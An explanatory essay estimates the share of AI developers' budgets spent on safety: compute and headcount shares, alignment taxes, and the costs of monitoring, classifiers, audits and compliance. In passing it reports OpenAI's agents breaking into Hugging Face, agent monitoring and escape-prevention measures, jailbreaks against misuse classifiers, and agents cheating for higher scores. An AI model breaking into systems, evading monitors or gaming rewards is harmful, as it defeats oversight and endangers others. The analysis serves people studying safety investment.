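# Is safety work a small share of AI development budgets, and does that weaken the incentive to neglect it?

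## What counts as safety spending, and as a share of what?

Companies that develop advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend their money on computer chips, electricity, data and staff. Some of it goes to safety work, meaning research, testing, monitoring, security and staff time meant to lower the chance or size of harm from an AI system. These harms range from fake intimate images of real people to cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that escape their developers' control. The safety share is the fraction of a stated total, such as the research budget or the number of staff, that is devoted to safety work.

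People who think safety is cheap disagree about whether that weakens the incentive to neglect it. Some think a developer has little reason to skimp when the cost is small. The blog post *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) argues that a few large and fairly conservative technology companies will probably dominate the market and can tolerate a small extra cost. Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated that the tests required by recent American safety bills would cost a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a model, though he was writing about competition with China and drew no conclusion about skimping. Others deny that a low cost settles the question. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Baker (2026) quotes at length in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, points out that a catastrophe could do far more damage than the developer is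 worth. Because bankruptcy caps the developer's loss, it has little incentive to prevent the worst outcomes if prevention has any real cost today. If Ball is right, a developer may neglect even cheap precautions.

### Kinds of safety work

Alignment research aims to make a system pursue what its developer intends, and to find out whether it does. Evaluations test what a model can do and tends to do, usually before release, such as whether it can break into critical infrastructure or help someone make a biological weapon. Monitoring uses software or people to watch running systems for misbehaviour. Security keeps outsiders from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Compliance covers written safety policies, reports to governments and protection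 for whistleblowers. Alexander lists all three among the requirements of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

These costs appear in different parts of a company's accounts. Alignment research and evaluations use research staff and research compute, which is the computing capacity used to develop models rather than serve customers. Monitoring a public product uses serving capacity every time a customer's request runs, so a count of research spending excludes it.

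Some work makes a model safer and also easier to sell. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kind of answers people preferred when comparing its outputs. OpenAI trained a model called InstructGPT this way. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment there, reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that human raters on average preferred a small InstructGPT to the ordinary GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. It is unclear whether the cost of such training counts as safety spending. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* argues that the major developers use RLHF because competition requires it, whether or not they care much about alignment.

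Security raises the same difficulty, since a developer would guard valuable weights even if their theft endangered nobody. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, argues that much safety work is ordinary engineering that a company might call "product", such as stopping a model from making things up or flattering its users.

One can sort such cases by purpose or by whether the firm would have paid for the work anyway. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* takes the second approach and separates the safety work that companies do for commercial reasons from the work they would otherwise leave undone. The division between the two changes as commercial reasons grow stronger or weaker. The same post argues that they grew much stronger after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models.

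Whether a developer would have done the work anyway is better evidence about its incentives than the purpose of the work. If a developer spends money on RLHF because customers like the result, that is poor evidence that it would also pay for a precaution customers won't notice. But outsiders can rarely observe what a company would have done, whereas team names and budget lines give at least some clue to purpose. Safety spending therefore has to be defined by purpose in practice. Where work that serves both safety and commercial purposes is large enough to matter, a careful estimate gives the share with and without it.

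### One firm, many shares

Suppose a hypothetical developer spends $200 million a year on safety work: $120 million on 160 staff, $60 million on compute and $20 million on outside testers. This is part of a $6 billion research and development budget: $4 billion for research compute, $1.5 billion for 2,000 technical staff, and $500 million for data and everything else. The final training run of its main model uses $500 million of the research compute budget. In the same year, the firm earns $15 billion in revenue and spends $30 billion on data centres and chips.

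| Total | Size | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $500 million | 40% |
| Technical staff | 2,000 people | 8% |
| Research compute | $4 billion | 5% |
| Research and development budget | $6 billion | 3.3% |
| Revenue | $15 billion | 1.3% |
| Capital spending | $30 billion | 0.7% |

The largest share is sixty times the smallest, although every row describes the same firm doing the same work. The row for research compute also divides safety spending, which is mostly salaries, by spending on computing alone. Comparing compute with compute and staff with staff, safety takes 1.5% of the firm's research compute and 8% of its technical staff. Both figures are accurate, so a critic could fairly quote the lower one and the firm's press office the higher one.

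The research and development budget is the best general-purpose total to compare safety spending with, because it covers both people and machines and because safety research competes with other research for the same money. The cost of the final training run is the natural comparison for judging whether a testing requirement would make a given model much more expensive to produce, but it leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts. Revenue gives a rough idea of what a firm can afford. Capital spending is the least helpful total, since it compares one year's running costs with buildings and chips that will last for several years and mostly serve customers.

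Even that budget is difficult to compare across companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report researcher headcount by team, how they divide compute among activities such as pre-training, evaluation and experimentation, and compute as a fraction of all research and development spending. They expect that companies already track their compute closely. Classifying each job on the cluster by its purpose is harder, and two companies' categories may not match because they organise their research differently.

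The definition of safety spending affects the share as much as the choice of budget does. Suppose the invented firm also spends $400 million of its research budget on RLHF. If it counts that as safety work, its share of the research and development budget rises from 3.3% to 10%. If it counts only alignment research and tests for dangerous capabilities, and these come to $60 million, the share falls to 1%. Alexander's estimate changed by a similar factor. He began with the direct cost of testing, then asked people who work at AI companies, who told him that complexity, personnel and delay made the true figure about ten times higher.

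### Actual share, required share and marginal cost

The actual share is what a developer spends on safety now. The required share is what it would have to spend to reach a stated level of risk. The two need not match. Our firm's 3.3% might be ample or only a tenth of what is required, and we couldn't tell which from its accounts. A low actual share therefore doesn't show that safety is cheap, because a firm that neglects safety will also have a low share.

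In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) asks what the right amount would be. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, shows why the answer may not be a single number. People sometimes talk of "solving" alignment, after which spending could stop, and sometimes of spending a constant fraction forever. Cotton-Barratt reconciles the two by letting the required fraction vary with how capable the technology has become, so that it may rise through a dangerous stretch and then fall. He measures safety spending against capability spending rather than the total, so a 10% rate means one dollar on safety for every ten on capabilities, or about 9% of the two together. He doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, and a required share is meaningless without one.

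Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of safety. A firm faces this cost when it decides whether to run another test or delay a release by another week, and it can differ greatly from the average cost. In a hypothetical case from Baker, the first $40 million of safety spending cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 100 in a million to 10 in a million, and the next $40 million cuts it from 10 to 1. Each sum reduces the risk tenfold, but the first removes 90 chances in a million and the second only 9, so each chance removed costs ten times as much with the second sum. A developer that has already bought the easy precautions may have a small total safety bill but still face a high price for the next improvement.

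Averages can also make a costly safeguard look cheap. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests reserving expensive, specialised AI agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If a safeguard triples the computing cost of a task but the developer applies it to only one task in a hundred, it adds 2% to the total computing bill. This approach depends on identifying the right tasks beforehand, which may be the harder problem.

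Safety spending also divides into research that a developer pays for once and the expense of applying the results to every model. Totals like those in *Safety tax functions* combine the two, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. A method that took years to invent may cost almost nothing to reuse, so its low cost today is weak evidence of what it will cost to invent the next one.

### The safety tax and opportunity cost

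Writers on AI safety often discuss these costs as a safety tax, or alignment tax, meaning the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system compared with a less safe equivalent. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits one alignment researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, with the idea and another, Paul Christiano, with popularizing it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) follows Christiano's 2019 work in defining the tax as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one. The *Alignment Tax* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this vocabulary developed, includes developers' time, extra compute and lost performance in the tax, and adds that if the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system.

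Leike divides the tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, a development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before it can go on sale. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes nearly the same division, into performance, cost and date.

Machine-learning papers often use the term more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also uses it to mean the general performance lost through such training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds the complexity of implementing a technique, and predicts that developers will adopt low-tax techniques more readily. A claim that a method has "almost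 no safety tax" may therefore mean only that test scores hold steady, even if the work takes forty engineers and delays the release by two months.

The tax can even be negative, as with InstructGPT, where customers preferred the aligned model. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are safe as well as capable.

Delay matters so much because of opportunity cost, which is what a developer gives up by using staff, compute or time for safety instead of something else. Suppose our firm's next model would bring in $300 million a month, and another round of testing costs $5 million but delays the launch by a month. If the firm never makes up the lost sales, the delay costs it sixty times as much as the testing and more than its entire safety budget, but only the $5 million appears in its accounts. *Contra Scott* makes a related objection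 to estimates based on direct costs, arguing that a legal department can slow a company down by far more than its share of the payroll would suggest.

### Who bears the harm

An externality is harm that a firm causes to others and does not pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that lets people create intimate images of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. The report adds that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

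A developer would bear part of most harms its models cause, because it may lose lawsuits, customers or the whole business. The internalised share is the fraction of the expected harm that it would bear in these ways. Baker's hypothetical company is worth $800 billion on paper but could lose perhaps $400 billion before it failed, so its internalised share of a catastrophe that does $5 trillion of damage is 8%. For a smaller accident that it had to pay for in full, the share would be 100%. The same firm can therefore have good reason to prevent ordinary failures but much weaker reason to prevent enormous ones. Market pressure can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of one model provider that supplies several competing firms, finds that the pursuit of profit can lead both the provider and its customers to invest in safety, though the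 amount depends heavily on the kind of competition they face.

A firm's safety research can also benefit others who did not pay for it, which is called a spillover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes joint research on AI safety as close to a public good, something people can use without having helped to fund it, and notes that much of its cost comes upfront. If a developer publishes a better way to detect deception in models, its rivals can use the method without sharing the cost of developing it.

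Underinvestment means spending less on safety than the amount that would minimise the total of safety costs and expected harm to everyone. It doesn't depend on safety's share of any budget. Even a firm that devotes 30% of its research to safety underinvests if one more precaution would cost $1 million and spare the public $10 million of expected harm, while 1% is enough if every further precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents.

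## How much do AI developers spend on safety now?

Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026. Glass.ai, a company that compiles business data from the web, counted 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people at four AI laboratories, or about 3.4%. Both figures may well be too low, for different reasons, and neither measures money spent. OpenAI has also described moving compute to safety, but the amount it moved is not the total that safety receives.

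### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published its estimate on 17 September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The post covers how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), and how it divides its compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it included compute because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

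About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week went to safety. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. The week ran from 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, evaluations and interpretability as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

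Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work and therefore called its figures conservative, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This rule could greatly understate the safety share. If, of every 100 units of compute, 6 went to safety, 10 served both purposes equally and 84 went to capabilities, the rule would give a safety share of 6%, whereas splitting the shared 10 units evenly would give 11%. The rule may also overstate the share. If a project that leaned only slightly towards safety was counted entirely as safety, some of the 6% went to making models more capable.

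Compute is also an imperfect measure of effort. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A team that spends a month reading transcripts for signs of deception may use almost no compute, while a single large training run can take up much of a company's research computing capacity. Safety work that uses 6% of the compute could therefore involve a considerably larger share of the researchers.

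One week is a short sample because the safety share depends on how much other work the company is doing. If safety normally takes 6 units out of 100 and the company then starts a training run that needs 50 more, the safety share drops to 4% even though no safety project was cut. July may also be a poor guide to the following months, because the Hugging Face incident happened that month and a company that reconsidered its safeguards afterwards could have changed its allocation. Anthropic intends to publish these measurements regularly, which would show how much the share moves.

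It is also unclear how much of the 6% is monitoring. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on the internal platform it uses most, and software checked every action before an agent carried it out. The software blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions it made that month, or at least 21,000. According to Mint, a second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. All this is safety work under the definition used here, but none of Infobae's three examples is monitoring. Whether monitoring is counted could change the total considerably, since OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

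### What the 12% refers to

News reports disagree about what Anthropic's second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, Mint, Business Today and Infobae all report that 12% of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety, which is the better-supported reading. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* comes close, reporting that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. But monitoring is only one kind of the safety work counted, and this wording could leave readers thinking that the company-wide share might be as high as 12%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute, which would make the figure unrelated to safety.

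If AI-driven research is a part of the research that the 6% covers, the two numbers together put a limit on its size. Let *x* be the fraction of research compute that AI-driven work uses, and *s* the safety share of everything else. Then

0.12*x* + *s*(1 − *x*) = 0.06.

Because *s* cannot be negative, *x* can be at most one half. If AI-driven work used a quarter of the compute, safety would take 4% of the rest. So Anthropic's agents put a larger fraction of their compute into safety than the rest of its research does. Large training runs use a lot of compute, and if most of them fall outside the AI-driven category, they would lower the safety share of the non-AI-driven work. The difference therefore needn't mean that the company prefers to give safety work to agents.

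### Could an outsider check the figure?

Anthropic calculated the 6% figure itself. It plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, so that they can monitor measurements like this one. According to Business Today, the company also acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements.

Two proposals from November 2026 show what a standard might involve. Both concern "pacing", which means slowing AI progress by limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of all its computing jobs, recording the chip-hours each job used and details such as the type of work, the user, the kind of chip and the model involved. The company would then adjust the chip-hours for how powerful each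 chip is, sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else, and publish the totals. In the paper's hypothetical examples, capabilities research takes 66% of compute at a company that isn't pacing and 20% at one that is.

Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of this scheme could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If they mean six percentage points of total compute, auditors could detect a fall in capabilities work from 66% to 20%, but could not tell whether safety receives 3% or 9%.

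Someone then has to decide what each job was for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to avoid a limit, so they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss capabilities work. Anthropic's treatment of mixed projects errs in the same direction. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a rule meant to slow AI progress, but a measure of safety effort that did the same would miss much of the work people do without large computers.

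Developers would have more reason to relabel ordinary work as safety if the safety share became a target. As long as nobody rewards a high share, a company gains little by calling a reliability project "safety". If a rule capped compute for capabilities work but exempted safety work, that label would let the company run more experiments.

### What OpenAI moved, and what it promised

Mark Chen of OpenAI told *MIT Technology Review* in September 2026 that the company had moved 5 to 10% of its compute from training new models to safety. This is the amount moved, not safety's total share, so it shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's 6%. If the figure refers to all of OpenAI's compute and safety had been receiving 1%, the new total would be 6 to 11%. If safety had already been receiving 6%, the total would be 11 to 16%.

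The size of the shift also depends on what the percentage is measured against. If training new models used half of OpenAI's compute and the company moved 5 to 10% of that half, safety would have gained only 2.5 to 5% of the total. The shift is also hard to interpret as a sign of lasting priorities, because OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training in August, as Constantin reported, and capacity freed by a pause is easier to reassign than capacity needed to train a new model.

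OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. Because that amount was fixed, OpenAI could have honoured the pledge in full while giving the team a shrinking share of its compute. If its capacity later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new capacity.

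Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that OpenAI never fulfilled its pledge of compute to its Superalignment team. Unnamed sources told the magazine that the company had turned down the team's requests for compute. They said Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to the magazine. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

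The anonymous sources may have had grievances, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, made a similar complaint under his own name. He resigned that month and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". His account supports the claim that the team lacked resources, but it doesn't establish how much compute the team received. The episode is reasonable evidence that a public pledge can fail inside a company when safety researchers must compete with product teams for capacity, though it reveals little about OpenAI's allocation in 2026.

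### Counting people

A headcount includes human work that compute figures miss, but it depends on who is classed as a safety worker. The companies objected that Glass.ai's count of 373 was too low. They have an interest in a higher number, but the objection is plausible because engineers on product teams also do safety work.

Besides the 373 safety staff Glass.ai counted, the four laboratories had more than 10,600 employees. If one in 28 of them worked full-time on safety, or one in 14 spent half their time on it, the true share would be double the published one. Glass.ai could easily have missed that many in companies where security staff, product engineers and lawyers all do some of the work. A share ten times as high is much harder to believe, because almost a third of the remaining employees would have to be safety staff whom Glass.ai had overlooked.

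If the 11,000 employees include salespeople, recruiters and accountants, safety's share of the research staff is higher than 3.4%. The combined figure also doesn't show how the four companies differ. For example, a company with 100 safety staff among 5,000 employees has a share of 2% and one with 80 among 1,000 has 8%, but their combined share is 3%.

Headcounts go out of date quickly. Anthropic transferred staff to safety in November 2026, and OpenAI's safety headcount had earlier fallen. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match humans across most kinds of work) and that only about 16 remained. This is one former employee's estimate, and it covers a narrower group than Glass.ai's count, so the two do not show a trend. But losing nearly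 half of a specialised group within months would barely change a company-wide percentage.

### Why publications mislead

The share of a developer's papers and blog posts that concern safety is a poor guide to its spending. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best methods for building capable models secret. They have more reason to publish safety research, because it can improve their reputation and they may want rivals to adopt it. If a developer completes 90 capabilities projects and 10 safety projects, then publishes 10 of the capabilities projects and 8 of the safety projects, safety makes up 44% of its publications but 10% of its projects. Developers may also withhold some safety work, since a detailed report on how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers.

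Papers also vary widely in cost. In December 2023, OpenAI's superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. According to Fortune's sources, the company had been refusing the team's requests for compute. Someone counting papers would have seen an active research programme, but not which projects the team abandoned for lack of compute.

### The figures together

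| Measure | Figure | Divided by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety compute, 13–20 July 2026 | About 6% | Compute for AI research and development | One week, the company's own count, mixed projects excluded |
| Anthropic's safety compute within AI-driven research, same week | About 12% | Compute for AI-driven research and development | Covers only part of the research |
| Compute OpenAI moved to safety, as described in September 2026 | 5 to 10% | OpenAI's compute, exact base unclear | A shift, with the starting level unknown |
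| OpenAI's pledge of July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by that date | A promise, reportedly never kept |
| Glass.ai's count at four laboratories | About 3.4% | More than 11,000 staff | Probably misses safety work outside safety teams |
| Kokotajlo's count at OpenAI, 2024 | From about 30 people to about 16 | No total given | One former employee's estimate of a narrow group |

Only the first and fifth rows estimate the share of a whole organisation's resources that goes to safety. They measure different resources at different sets of companies, so Anthropic's higher percentage is not evidence that it is more careful than the laboratories Glass.ai studied.

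Companies' financial statements usually group costs under headings such as research and development, sales, and administration, so an alignment researcher's salary goes into the same line as that of a colleague who trains larger models. These statements can show how much a developer spends on research, but not how much of that goes to safety.

The invented developer from earlier can roughly illustrate the compute and staff shares in money. It spends $4 billion on research compute and $1.5 billion on technical staff, out of a research and development budget of $6 billion. If safety received 6% of the compute and 3.4% of the staff spending, it would get $240 million and $51 million, just under 5% of the budget. If Glass.ai had missed so many people that the true staff share was 10%, the total would rise only to 6.5%. If the staff share stayed at 3.4% but counting mixed projects more generously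 doubled the compute share to 12%, the total would reach about 9%. For a developer that spends most of its research money on computing, the disputed headcount therefore affects the answer less than how a few large computing projects are classified.

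## What do individual safeguards cost?

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its new safety monitoring added a compute overhead of about 20%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines this as "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than adjusting its weights. The 20% is therefore a share of only the inference compute that OpenAI monitors, not of all its computing. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* misstates the figure as a fifth of AI companies' resources, though the article itself reports it correctly.

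Most published prices for safeguards need to be read with the same care, because a developer pays for monitoring whenever a model runs, but for an audit only once a year or once per model.

### Monitoring

OpenAI's August requirement applied whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). It also covered all tool use by Astra, a stronger model OpenAI had not yet released. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, because the model has to produce the attempts that the training rewards. OpenAI did not disclose what fraction of its total compute this amounted to. Constantin adds that the company said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, so OpenAI bears the cost.

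The missing fraction determines how large the cost is. If monitored inference makes up a fraction *m* of a developer's compute, monitoring adds 0.2*m* to the total, and its share of the enlarged total is

0.2*m* / (1 + 0.2*m*).

If a tenth of the compute is monitored inference, monitoring takes about 2% of the new total. At a quarter it takes just under 5%, and even if all the compute were monitored inference, it would take only 17%.

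The hypothetical developer from earlier spends $4 billion a year on research compute. If a quarter of that were monitored inference, a 20% overhead would cost $200 million, as much as the firm now spends on all its safety work.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. This has probably raised the dollar cost, but the 20% rate may not apply to ordinary customer traffic. OpenAI warned in August that the cost varied substantially between training and evaluation workloads. The rate is also OpenAI's own measurement, made weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when the company had reason to show that it was making a costly effort.

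### Evaluations and outside audits

Computing costs for a standard set of tests are small by comparison. Tech Jack Solutions, citing a report by the EvalEval Coalition, puts one run of an agent benchmark suite at about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts at tasks by nine models, or less than $2 an attempt. The figure is second-hand, and the suite measures what agents can do rather than whether they are safe, but safety tests involve similar computing. Costs varied 33-fold with the choice of scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

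A hundred such runs would cost $4 million, or 0.1% of our firm's spending on research compute. Five specialists to design the tests and read the results would cost nearly as much for a year, since the firm spends $750,000 a year on each member of its safety staff. Tests for deception or for dangerous knowledge of biology depend heavily on such people, so a price per run leaves out much of the tests' cost, as well as any delay to the launch.

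*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates the cost of outside audits at four levels of assurance. The lowest costs about $300,000 to $600,000, the next $1 million or more, and the upper two several million dollars a year. The paper says these estimates carry "very high uncertainty". It also argues for outside audits, which may bias its estimates downward. But they would have to be too low by a very large factor for audits to cost as much as monitoring. Even if the most thorough audit cost our firm $30 million a year, that would be only 0.5% of the research and development budget.

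### Misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier is a program, often a smaller language model, that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic built a set of them to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons through jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running the model without them. The researchers calculated this from a random sample of real queries, using estimated prices for each unit of text read and written. The next generation adds about 1%, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

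The first version was expensive because it ran extra language models alongside the main one. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog gives a similar cost, about 25%, for using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, followed the cost through several designs:

| Design | Compute cost, previous generation = 100 | Share of real queries refused |
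|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Having the classifier read each answer together with its question made the system harder to fool but raised the cost by half. An updated classifier and more efficient software then cut that cost to a third. Screening all traffic with a smaller classifier, and passing only about a tenth of it to the larger one, cut the remaining cost by almost half.

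The final version does its first screening with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces while writing its answer. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per unit of text, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. Only 5.5% of traffic went on to a full classifier. If the previous generation used compute equal to 23.7% of inference, the final version, at 3.5% of that, uses about 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's rounded figure.

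Anthropic sells the models that these classifiers guard and would like the safeguard to look cheap, but the saving is believable because it follows from the arithmetic. Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, and a classifier of the same size would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model. The figure also covers only one family of dangers. A developer that wanted equally strong protection against help with cyberattacks would need to train and run more classifiers, though they might share some of the screening.

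The 1% also excludes the one-off costs of inventing and testing the system. The paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic. If each had spent three months on it, their time would have cost about $5.4 million at our firm's cost per member of safety staff. Outside testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version.

### Security

Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without its developer's monitoring or classifiers. Protecting weights is a recognised part of safety work, but developers report its cost much less often than that of classifiers. The nearest recent evidence concerns research environments, where OpenAI reports that higher security standards have "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure. The company isolated untrusted code more strictly, cut riskier work off from the internet and reduced the default access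 of staff and software. Its main aim was to stop models from escaping, but many of these measures would also make weights harder to steal.

Some of the cost of security is engineering that a developer pays for once and then maintains, and the rest is researchers' time. If access controls took up 1% of the working hours of our firm's 2,000 technical staff, the lost time would be worth $15 million a year, and it would not appear in any security budget. A developer would buy some of this security anyway, to protect its business.

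Security failures also cost money. Experts consulted for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) thought OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That excludes staff time and the cost of pausing training. Even the upper figure would be 0.25% of our firm's research and development budget, so the cost of the investigation alone would give a large developer little financial reason to prevent the next attack.

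### Lost performance

A classifier doesn't change the main model's weights, so it reduces performance only by blocking useful answers. In 2025, the first generation raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on 1 January 2026, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, which is correct relative to the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But in the later paper's comparison, the previous design refused only 0.073% of queries, so the improvement is about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. The paper also counts every refused query, including any that deserved refusal, so the true rate of mistaken refusals may be lower than 0.05%.

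An average over all users can hide a serious problem for a few of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests. Suppose 1% of queries concern the relevant parts of biology and chemistry, and all the mistaken refusals fall among them. Then an overall mistaken refusal rate of 0.05% means that scientists have one in twenty of these queries refused, which might be enough to make a laboratory switch to another supplier.

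In the same research, one kind of jailbreak caused a much larger drop in performance, which is not part of the safety tax. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a test of advanced science questions, but 32% when the researchers wrapped the questions in the jailbreak. That loss falls on the attacker, because the jailbreak makes the model worse at the task.

The effect of safety training is harder to measure than that of filtering, because the training changes the model itself. Measuring it requires scores for the same model with and without the training, and developers seldom publish both for the models they sell. OpenAI now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models, but did not report how this affects their abilities. Safety training can improve a model's abilities, as it did for InstructGPT, but that result is several years old, and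 training a chatbot to be helpful is a different task from training an agent not to cheat when cheating would earn a higher score.

### Compliance with the law

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros, using an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI, and noted that only a handful of companies made them. The Commission had proposed the law, so it had an interest in showing that the firms most affected could afford to comply.

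*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo for policymakers, estimated what the duties would cost a developer. It assumed that each model would need external evaluations and five full-time staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries. At our firm's $750,000 per employee per year, those 15 months of staff time would cost about $940,000, or 2% of a $50 million training run. The memo used assumptions that raise the cost, apparently to show that even a high estimate would be modest. Its estimate was also based on a draft by the European Parliament rather than the final law.

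The code of practice that the EU later issued for these developers contains no estimate. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it states only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The same article cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office, which has no obvious stake in the answer, of roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year afterwards. But that estimate is for "high-risk" systems, a separate category in the Act that includes software for screening job applicants, so it is of little use for estimating what a company that trains a frontier model would spend to meet its duties.

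California's SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047, the bill that preceded it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's annual outside audits and its mandatory safety procedures before training. Most of the remaining requirements are for writing and reporting. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and an analysis for the California Legislature gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

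The main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that there are about five to eight of them. If the law cost one of these companies $5 million a year, that would be at most 1% of its revenue. Scott Alexander's tenfold correction, mentioned earlier, is a reason to treat such figures with caution, especially since he supports these laws.

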